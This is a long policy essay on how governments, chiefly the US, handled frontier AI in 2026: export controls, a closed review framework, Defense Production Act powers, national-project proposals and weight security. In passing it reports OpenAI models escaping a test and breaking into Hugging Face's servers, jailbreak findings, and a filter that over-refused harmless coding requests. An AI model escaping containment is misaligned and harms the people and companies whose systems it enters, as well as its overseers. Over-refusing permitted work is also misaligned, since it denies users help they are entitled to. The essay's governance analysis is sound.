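Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refused more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, computing power for research and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

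These promises went further than the voluntary early access that the executive order had requested from companies four weeks earlier. Anthropic had worked with officials for months and might have agreed to most of the promises anyway. But other companies were watching, and Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the order.

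OpenAI seems to have understood what the government wanted. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June the company privately agreed with the government to release its newest models only to vetted partners at first. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a government-mandated preview of the GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, which makes the arrangement sound less voluntary.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

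The legal basis for the June order was weak. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately notify a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The regulation concerns countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's letter covered people from every country.

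Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the more basic question of whether using Fable is an export at all. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology has been "released". Fable's users type questions and get answers, but never see the model weights or source code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has held that potential access to a technology is not a release.

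The department's best reply would probably be distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this. But in a similar case, the export rules do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in America as an export, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code. The order was therefore easier to justify under these rules for Anthropic employees who handle the weights directly than for the company's customers.

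The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. The government had also backed down in the *Progressive* and Bernstein cases before a higher court could settle the question. Officials keep a legally doubtful power for longer if they stop using it before a judge rules on it. Kessler was still citing this power in July.

### A framework that officials would not publish

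The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was finished but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework was not classified, but the official said this did not mean that the White House was going to "broadcast" it to everyone.

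The next day, people who had been briefed on White House meetings with the industry described the contents to reporters. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the main points:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. There is no clear definition of either phrase.
- The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release.
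- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and a detailed log of who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. Testing these models gives more accurate results, because late training can change what a model can do. But the government then learns about a new capability when the company has already paid to develop the model and is impatient to start selling it.

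The exclusion of open models is the oddest part. If the aim is to find dangerous abilities before release, open models need the review more, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a company can switch off a closed model within hours, as Anthropic did. The administration may have judged that developers of open models would not cooperate, or that American rules could not reach the Chinese companies that make many of the best ones. But developers could refuse to cooperate with any voluntary scheme, and the limited reach of American rules does not explain leaving out American open models.

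The secrecy caused practical problems. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefings would know too little about the reviews to volunteer for them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or which partners would get them early.

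On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the rules for choosing partners and the legal authority for the scheme. It did not ask for the classified tests or thresholds. It sued the agencies on 1 September after receiving nothing. It also asked the court for a quick decision, arguing that new models appear every few weeks and each one goes through the review before anyone can question the rules.

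The complaint describes the arrangement as a secret system of regulation. This is one side's description in a lawsuit, and companies remained formally free to refuse. But the complaint usefully contrasts the arrangement with the response to an accident that July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI and two independent research groups had published long reports on what went wrong. Outside researchers working on fixes could read those reports, but they could not find out whether the government had tested for the same failure in its review.

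The good case for hiding the test questions does not extend to the rules for taking part, because a hacker gains nothing from knowing how many days a review lasts or who can apply to be a partner. In 1945, the Smyth Report's editors at least asked how long others would need to discover each fact before deciding whether to hide it. Reporters published the main points of this framework within two days.

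### The September Accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX moved towards a different kind of check, outside audit. That day Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments with the industry called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (A separate order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" from then on. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that this did not change the legal definition.)

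Reuters reported in December 2026 that these six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

Outside auditors could provide some of the independent checking that the NSA's process lacks. They could also observe how a company behaves between releases, which a 30-day test of a finished model does not cover. But an auditor whom the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient, especially before there are standards to apply. The companies' commitments are also voluntary, so they can withdraw them. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s also began with good cooperation, which faded once researchers saw little reason to continue.

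### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies and cannot block a release. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Anthropic lists it among the organisations that tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact between the company and its government testers at critical times.

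Britain is again good at assessing a technology that it relies on Americans to build. The terms of Lutnick's letter of 12 June covered foreign organisations as well as individuals, so they shut out the British institute only days after it had helped to test the model. The United States had also shut British scientists out of most of its atomic work in late 1942, and the two countries did not settle that dispute until August 1943.

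China has gone further in compelling its companies. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, anyone offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. These checks are much closer to licensing than anything in Trump's order, but they mostly cover political content, and a model highly capable of hacking could still pass them.

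The Chinese government has also tried to control what its researchers tell foreigners. The Wall Street Journal reported early in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear that they might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them. Those who travelled anyway had to report their plans and describe the trip afterwards. This was official advice, not a published law, so outsiders can't tell how strictly officials enforce it. The state was guarding what its experts knew about future models, but it still let companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek continue to publish the weights of their current ones, which foreigners could download.

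### How far each government has gone

The table compares the three governments on the five steps.

| Step | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes, publicly from Anthropic in April 2026 | Yes, and early enough to set up an institute in 2023 | Probably, but there is little public evidence |
| Expert assessment | Yes, by CAISI and the NSA | Yes, by the AI Security Institute | Compulsory, but mainly about content |
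| Political commitment | To buy and review frontier models, not to build them | To test them | To lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal set in 2017 |
| Closure of information | Partial: classified thresholds and an unpublished framework | Very little | Partial: pressure on researchers who travel |
| Full-scale production | By private companies | Not by the government | By companies, with state support |

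The American entry for political commitment is the most debatable. NSPM-11 could be the start of mobilisation, since it orders agencies to acquire frontier models quickly and plan secure places to run them. But the government is acting as a large customer that sometimes threatens its suppliers. Trump did not redirect workers or materials to a single goal, and none of these measures amounts to a national AI project.

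American officials have also restricted different things than their predecessors did. Groves and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep people from learning how to make a bomb. For 18 days, the June order stopped Anthropic's customers from using the product, but it did not prevent the company's researchers from publishing what they knew.

The assessment is less complete than it looks. The MAUD Committee told ministers how much uranium a bomb would need, how much the project would cost and when it could be ready. For an AI model that can hack, officials most need to know how soon a rival, or anybody with a downloaded model, could do the same, because that determines whether a ban would delay others by years or not at all. CAISI and the NSA may have estimated this, but the only comparison published during the June dispute came from Anthropic, which said that rivals already had the abilities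 described in the Amazon report.

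## Mobilisation and central control applied to frontier AI

By December 2026 the American government was testing and buying frontier models, but private companies still decided what to build. Some people want the government to go much further and bring the most advanced work under one authority, in a national AI project. They usually compare this to the Manhattan Project, which had a single commander, priority access to materials, government money and private contractors, and pursued several technical approaches at once. The AI industry already has some of these features, but others would be hard to reproduce.

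### The proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would have its own AI project by 2027 or 2028. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at every kind of mental work, and then superintelligence, which would far surpass them. He expected the leading companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. This was mainly a forecast, but he also argued that companies could not stop China from stealing their models and that no chief executive should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence.

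Aschenbrenner thought a frightening demonstration would convince Washington, such as an AI system that could hack critical systems by itself. Mythos came fairly close to this in 2026, and the government responded with tests, a short export ban and a voluntary framework. This response counts somewhat against his forecast, though the forecast runs until 2028 and he may have had a bigger shock in mind.

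The top recommendation in the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. A few months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both phrases leave it largely unclear who would run such a project or what it would own.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is much more detailed and draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris would probably have the Department of Energy, which has experience with secret laboratories and supercomputers, supervise the project and leave the daily work to companies. New data centres would be built far from cities, because engineers apparently cannot make existing ones secure enough. A counterintelligence team would also work to delay China's projects. Some claims, such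 as that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company, are hard to check because many of the interviewees are anonymous and Harris and Harris blacked out several passages.

Some people support public control for reasons other than worry about China. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues from the left that oligarchs should not own something so dangerous. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he did not think this likely on the current path.

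### How much would government money add?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, applied the bomb programme's peak share of national income, 0.4 per cent, to the American economy of mid-2025, which was worth about $30.5 trillion a year. The result was $122 billion. (If the economy has since grown by 5 per cent in money terms, the figure is now about $128 billion.)

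| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb programme's peak year, scaled to 2025 | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak year during the Apollo moon programme, scaled to 2025 | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Largest cloud companies' infrastructure, forecast for 2025 | $300 billion | about 1% |
| Anthropic's future commitments, disclosed in November 2026 | $895 billion | Spread over several years |

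The forecast for the cloud companies comes from Harris and Harris, who note that most of the money was for AI. Fortune reported the Anthropic figure, which is mostly for computing and infrastructure. We can't add it to the cloud companies' spending, because Anthropic's payments help fund their data centres. The Anthropic figure is about seven times what the bomb programme spent in its peak year, at today's scale. That year accounted for more than half of the programme's spending, so the whole programme would cost less than about $260 billion on the same scale, which is less than a third of Anthropic's commitment.

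Berg and Ho also estimated how large a model a national project could train. Their calculation for a project on the scale of Apollo goes roughly like this:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 per cent of it on hardware. Chips improve by about 30 per cent a year for the same price, so the hardware is worth about $780 billion at first-year prices.
2. Each dollar buys 22 billion calculations a second, which gives $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ calculations a second in total.
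3. The project trains one model for 100 days, using 40 per cent of the chips' capacity and a less precise kind of arithmetic that doubles their speed. This comes to about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$ calculations.

That is nearly 6,000 times the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If spending took the same share of national income as the bomb programme did, the same method would give nearly 3,000 times the computing used for GPT-4.

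Berg and Ho's second method assumed that the project would take over the AI hardware American companies were already on course to buy. This gave about two and a half times as much computing power as the first method. The companies were heading towards spending about $230 billion a year on hardware, nearly as large a share of the economy as Apollo took. Government funding on that scale would therefore add little if it only replaced private investment.

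Most of the gain would come from pooling hardware. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI hardware under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power as it would otherwise have. The computing power used for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would bring progress forward by roughly one year.

Their main estimate, a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027, looks optimistic for a government that has not yet started. It was based on three years of spending from 2025, and a project founded in 2027 would depend almost entirely on hardware companies had already bought. Developers also have to run smaller experiments before a very large training run, and extra money does little to speed those up.

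Government money would matter more if investors lost confidence and the companies could not pay for what they had promised to buy. Harris and Harris also want the government to fund security, oversight and research on controlling AI systems, because companies have too little commercial reason to do so. This work would cost far less than the data centres.

### Priority for power and chips

A national AI project could afford electricity but might struggle to get it in time, just as General Groves struggled to get machine tools. Berg and Ho calculate that their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. The generating equipment might cost only about $8 billion, but plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. Priority orders could help the project get turbines sooner, or let it take power from existing plants,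 but other customers would lose out.

Chips are harder to secure because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. An American priority order can bind Nvidia, which designs and sells them, but not a factory abroad. Berg and Ho admit that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for starting a national project, could also cut off the project's chip supply. Harris and Harris add that some essential data-centre parts have no suppliers outside China. They expect that the Chinese government would never announce an embargo, and that American buyers would only notice longer and longer delays.

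The most accessible chips are therefore the ones already in American data centres, where companies are using them.

### Taking over computing power by law

The obvious legal tool is the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that the Act's main section contains several powers, some much better established than others.

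The government regularly uses its power to have its orders filled before those of other customers, including orders for software. It can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defence. Officials rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War, but have hardly used allocation since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

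*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US government might use these powers to centralise AI development without nationalising any company. The president would declare the project necessary for national defence, require cloud companies to accept its contracts, and allocate so much computing power to it that nobody else could train a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI would keep their shareholders, staff and existing products, but the result would still be close to nationalisation because they could build their next models only inside the project.

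Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but says experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when presidents claim vast powers from vague laws, and used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. It is also unclear whether the government can use the Act to demand products that a company does not already sell. This matters more for research than for computing power, which cloud companies already rent out. Officials could probably make a stronger case for taking over a data centre than for ordering a company's scientists to design a new model.

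The Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), it was due to lapse on 30 September 2026. A draft of that summer's stopgap spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, and the authorities it granted last until 11 December at the latest, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A project meant to last for years could not safely depend on extensions of a few months.

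A president may not need to win in court, because a company that expects an order may agree to terms first. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. One official said they could have forced the company to move production to military projects. Attack of the Fanboy's summary of the story, *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act to bring Jensen Huang back to Nvidia?*, includes a Pentagon official's denial that the conversations took place. If the report is right, officials saw the Act as a way to influence who runs a company, which is very different from getting an order filled sooner.

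### One commander, one team?

Groves could settle conflicts between plants because he was in charge of all of them. Someone with similar authority over American AI could stop companies from cutting corners to beat one another, and could delay a model without losing customers to a competitor. This is probably the best argument for a single project. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. No company can do that alone while its rivals continue.

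But a single authority is also a single point of failure. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee a superintelligence project might end up with more power than any leader in history. They want major decisions to require several people's approval, and they want an oversight team that talks directly to researchers, not just to their managers. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model, and would also let technical staff call an emergency halt.

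Pooling the hardware would also reduce parallel development. The United States already gets some of the benefit of parallel development for free, because several companies are working separately on frontier models at their own expense. If the government merged them, the combined team would have more computing power but fewer independent chances to notice a mistake such as the wartime engineers' early rejection of the centrifuge.

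The companies' routes are admittedly not very independent. They train broadly similar models on similar chips, so a problem with the basic method would probably affect them all. Variety may matter more in safety research, where there is less agreement on what works. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a national project give each safety approach its own team.

### Working through contractors

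Contracting is the wartime feature that would carry over most easily to frontier AI. Aschenbrenner expects the government to work with AI companies much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. The Manhattan Project had DuPont build and run its plutonium plant for similar reasons.

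DuPont, however, had no other customers for plutonium, whereas AI companies sell their models to the public and have investors who expect profits. Harris and Harris suggest letting those investors earn money from any model the project considers safe to sell. This might keep private money coming in, but it would also give everyone involved a financial reason to decide that a model was safe, so that decision would need to be made by people independent of those who profit.

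### Could the government stay a customer?

Some critics think a national project is unnecessary. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments mostly buy these from open industries and keep secret only the last few steps, such as the design of a particular aircraft. On this view a frontier model is a general ingredient like electricity, which the military can combine with secret data and its own software without owning the industry. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that people call for central control, or even government ownership, in every major technological revolution.

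Supporters can reply that a frontier model is closer to a finished weapon than steel is. Someone who steals a steel mill's output still has to design a tank, whereas someone who steals the weights of a model like Mythos can use it for skilled hacking as soon as they can run it. So the disagreement depends largely on how much work it takes to put a general model to military use. The evidence from 2026 suggests that hacking takes little further work. Designing and manufacturing new weapons probably still takes a great deal, because somebody has to test and build them.

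Other critics expect the government to gain control gradually. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures such as export controls, large government contracts and part-ownership, and rarely with a seizure. On that definition it is already under way, since the government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company. Gradual control lets officials choose a remedy for each problem, such as restricting a company's customers or placing inspectors in its laboratories. They can also reverse a bad decision more easily than they could break up a merged company.

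So far the gradual view fits American policy better than Aschenbrenner's does. But a collection of separate measures may leave nobody in charge during an emergency, and no single measure stops companies from racing each other. Separate measures also make accountability harder, because Congress would have to vote on the budget of a national project but need not vote on every threat or private understanding between officials and a company.

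### Rivals and safety

Groves built his factories without Germany noticing, but everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that an AI project's energy use would reveal it. They expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American project. Sceptics also cite the Allies' mistaken belief that they were racing Germany to the bomb.

Harris and Harris reply that China is already racing, and that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke theft and sabotage anyway. These points are reasonable, but they show only that both paths are risky. Under the plan in their report, the American project would announce that it is seeking a decisive advantage and attack its rival's laboratories to keep its lead. That would give the rival a stronger reason to retaliate than a company selling software does.

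In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a national project with other paths, using ratings based on their own judgment. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction if development continues on its current course.

| Path | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
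| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Even these critics think a national project would be better than the present path at preventing misuse, because a single project could limit who gets dangerous models, and no worse at preventing loss of control. They object mainly to the higher risks of war and dictatorship. Somebody who worries most about terrorists with biological weapons could agree with every rating in their table and still prefer the national project to light regulation.

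Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and it could kill millions of people within half an hour. The head of an AI company also makes decisions that could harm millions, but the harm would come later, when people misuse a released model. The analogy usefully draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much power, but it directs policy towards getting the technology before China, which would not stop an American customer from misusing an American model.

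A supporter could answer that a national project would control releases as well as development, which is why Barnett and Scher rate its misuse risk as low. But the project would then have to keep its best models from most of the public, perhaps for years. Investors would dislike that, and so might voters who had been promised the benefits.

### Mobilising for defence or for a slower pace

Governments can also mobilise for defence rather than to build AI faster. A defensive programme would pay to repair old software in hospitals and power companies, and to prepare for biological attacks. Government money would help a good deal here, because the organisations most at risk often can't pay for the work and no investor will profit from it. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, received no new funding. A defensive programme that took one per cent of the bomb programme's share of national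 income would cost about $1.2 billion a year.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, consider how a government could prepare to slow the riskiest AI research. They worry about AI systems that automate AI research, which could speed up progress with little warning. Under their plan, officials would first define when such automation becomes dangerous. If a company passed that point, the government would offer it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Like wartime mobilisation, this would redirect resources to a public goal, but it would leave the companies intact. Fist and colleagues are not sure the plan would do more good than harm, so they favour preparations that would be worth making even if the danger never arrived, such as better government expertise.

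Barnett and Scher go further and want governments to build what they call an off switch, the technical and legal ability to halt frontier development everywhere. Like a national project, it would rely heavily on control over specialised chips. A government that knew where all the large data centres were, and could decide who used them, could concentrate the computing power in one project or shut it off. The legal powers for a crash programme and for a halt therefore overlap a good deal, and a president who obtained them for one purpose could use them for the other.

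A halt also needs other countries to take part, and each would want proof that the rest had stopped. Harris and Harris want tamper-proof chips that can report how they are being used, but they think these are years away. Both they and Hastings-Woodhouse would have a national project develop the chips. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project's leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race, though leaders who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on winning might find it very hard to stop.

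## Secrecy and compartmentalisation applied to frontier AI

A government can get AI companies to keep secrets without owning them. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. According to VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

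The administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. This would be compartmentalisation inside private companies, at the government's request. The companies seem to have continued at least some tests, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

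On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies warned the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some current encryption. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

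The government and the companies had revealed that the weaknesses existed while trying to keep the rest secret. With any dangerous AI system, a government might want to hide four things: that a capability exists, how developers achieved it, the model weights, and the test results.

### How long each secret could last

A capability is hard to hide for long because the people it threatens need to know about it. The weaknesses in encryption stayed secret for some months, until the government announced them so that organisations would switch to safer methods. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported that an official would not name the companies involved, but two of them identified themselves that weekend. If a model already on sale has the capability, customers may discover it within days.

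Even a vague warning can help an attacker. The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the agency did not say anyone had weakened these methods, and that it did not approve them for such networks anyway. A foreign codebreaker might still examine those methods first. Groves had a similar worry in 1943, when the censors had to tell editors which subjects to avoid.

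Methods can stay secret for longer. One rough guide to how long is the lag between open models and the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open model's score on a common index. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports another estimate, by the non-profit Mozilla, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

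| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, in December 2026 | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, in September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

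The private benchmarks probably measure real ability better, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. A plausible range is therefore three to ten months.

A secret could last longer than that, because these gaps start when a closed model goes on sale, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Developers of open models also learn from the leading companies' papers and models' answers, so they would probably fall further behind if those companies published and sold less. But other closed labs can be much closer behind. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in encryption independently, and nobody outside China knows exactly what the unreleased Chinese models can do.

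The atomic bomb's secrets lasted about as long. The Soviet Union had a summary of the MAUD Committee's conclusions within about two months and, by Ord's dates, learned about plutonium roughly two years after American scientists isolated the element. It needed spies to do this, but an AI company's rivals may catch up without any.

A model's weights lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally good model, so a company may need to protect them for only a year or so. This is much easier than protecting a bomb design, which stays dangerous for decades. The argument fails if the leading model speeds up its owner's research so much that rivals stop catching up. A thief who copied the weights would then gain far more than a few months' advantage.

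A downloaded model is also less useful to a criminal than to a state, because most people who have the file cannot run it on their own machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese open model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and that Mozilla's configuration for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips.

A government can hide test results for years if the model never goes on sale. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, whose abilities outsiders cannot check. Results that describe flaws in real computer systems should stay secret until someone fixes the flaws, but after that there is much less reason to hide them.

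### Protecting weights and methods

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes five security levels for AI models proposed by RAND, an American research institute. Level 1 protects against amateur hackers and untargeted attacks, and each higher level assumes a more skilled and better-funded attacker. Level 5 should stop the most capable state intelligence agencies, which can put more than 1,000 specialists on operations lasting years. Some might try to break into the computers while others recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery, or measure a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues about the model inside.

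The simplest protection is to keep the weights in a purpose-built data centre with no connection to the outside world. Governments already do highly classified work in buildings like this, which have thick walls and armed guards. Nobody may bring in a phone or fitness tracker, and few people can enter more than one working area. An AI project would also have to check that its suppliers had not hidden flaws in the chips and other hardware.

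The large size of model weight files helps the defender. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy 1.56 terabytes in about 21 minutes. If the owner limited all outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, the same theft would take nearly five years. This limit would work well for a model in a research laboratory but not for one sold to the public, because 10 kilobytes is only about 1,700 words and a popular model generates far more than that every second.

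Selling access creates other risks. Researchers have extracted part of an OpenAI model by sending it questions, and a rival can train its own model on the answers. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers in 2025 that nobody could reliably connect an AI system to the internet and prevent attackers from extracting its weights. Full protection would therefore require not selling the model.

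Guarding against leaks by employees is harder than securing buildings. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked many of its documents in 2013, the NSA began to treat every employee as a possible risk. It now requires two authorised people to approve sensitive actions and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. AI agents working inside a programme are a new kind of insider, since they may have access to many files and nobody can run a background check on them.

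Nevo said that most work in AI labs does not require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, so only small groups would have to follow the strictest of these controls. Restricting access to the weights is a better use of compartmentalisation than Groves's, because researchers can still talk to each other.

Methods are hard to protect because employees remember them and take them along when they change jobs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* divides what a spy might pass on into simple ideas, engineering details and research taste (a sense of which problems are worth pursuing). Ideas are easy to steal, but they matter less if progress comes mostly from building larger models. Engineering details can fill thousands of pages, but a spy can still copy them. Research taste is very hard to write down, so the most practical way for a rival to get it is to hire the researcher.

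#### Cost and delay

Much of the cost would come from lost sales and from the new data centres that Harris and Harris propose, whose power stations could take years to build. A company that kept its best model off the internet would lose the income that pays for the next one. Protecting only a small research site would be much cheaper and quicker, but the model would be exposed as soon as the company sold it.

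Vetting also causes delays. According to AI Frontiers, a standard government background check can take months or years. If the leading company is only three to ten months ahead, rivals might discover a secret before a new employee is cleared to work on it.

#### How secure the companies are now

Most of the evidence that AI companies are easy to penetrate comes from people who want stronger security, some of them anonymous. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the encryption work, and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on the answers of an OpenAI model, which is different from breaking in. These reports do not show how often thieves have succeeded. Still, companies that hire quickly and serve millions of customers probably cannot keep out the world's best spies.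 Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their security after finding the weaknesses in encryption, so they evidently thought it could be better.

### Foreign researchers

AI Frontiers cites one count in which nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, defined as roughly the best fifth, come originally from China, judging by where they took their first degree. This is not the share at American companies, because many of these researchers never left China, and some who did have become American citizens. But the count suggests that a strict nationality rule would exclude many of the people a secret project would most want to hire.

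The export order of June 2026 briefly barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from its newest models. A longer ban would force companies to move foreign employees to less sensitive work or dismiss them. Some would take their knowledge to other countries, where the American government could not supervise them. Vannevar Bush kept physicists of doubtful reliability inside the bomb programme in 1942 for a similar reason.

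Supporters of nationality rules can reply that foreign governments can threaten employees' relatives who still live at home, however loyal those employees are. This is a serious concern, and it may justify closer checks on people with direct access to model weights. But nationality is a poor general test of loyalty. A ban on foreigners at Los Alamos would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, but also Frisch, Peierls and, in the early years, Fermi. It would not have stopped Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, who were both born in New York.

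*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that future AI spies might act out of nationalism, for money, or because they believe software should be open to everyone. The last motive would be especially hard to screen for, because the belief is legal and common among AI researchers.

Isolation would also deter recruits, whatever their nationality. Physicists went to Los Alamos during a world war and had few other places to do similar work, whereas many employers now compete for AI engineers. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

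### Could AI research be secret from the moment it exists?

Making AI research secret from the moment it is created, as Restricted Data is, would require a new law. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts might treat such a law. They think classifying dangerous AI research is sound policy, so their doubts about the law carry more weight than an opponent's would.

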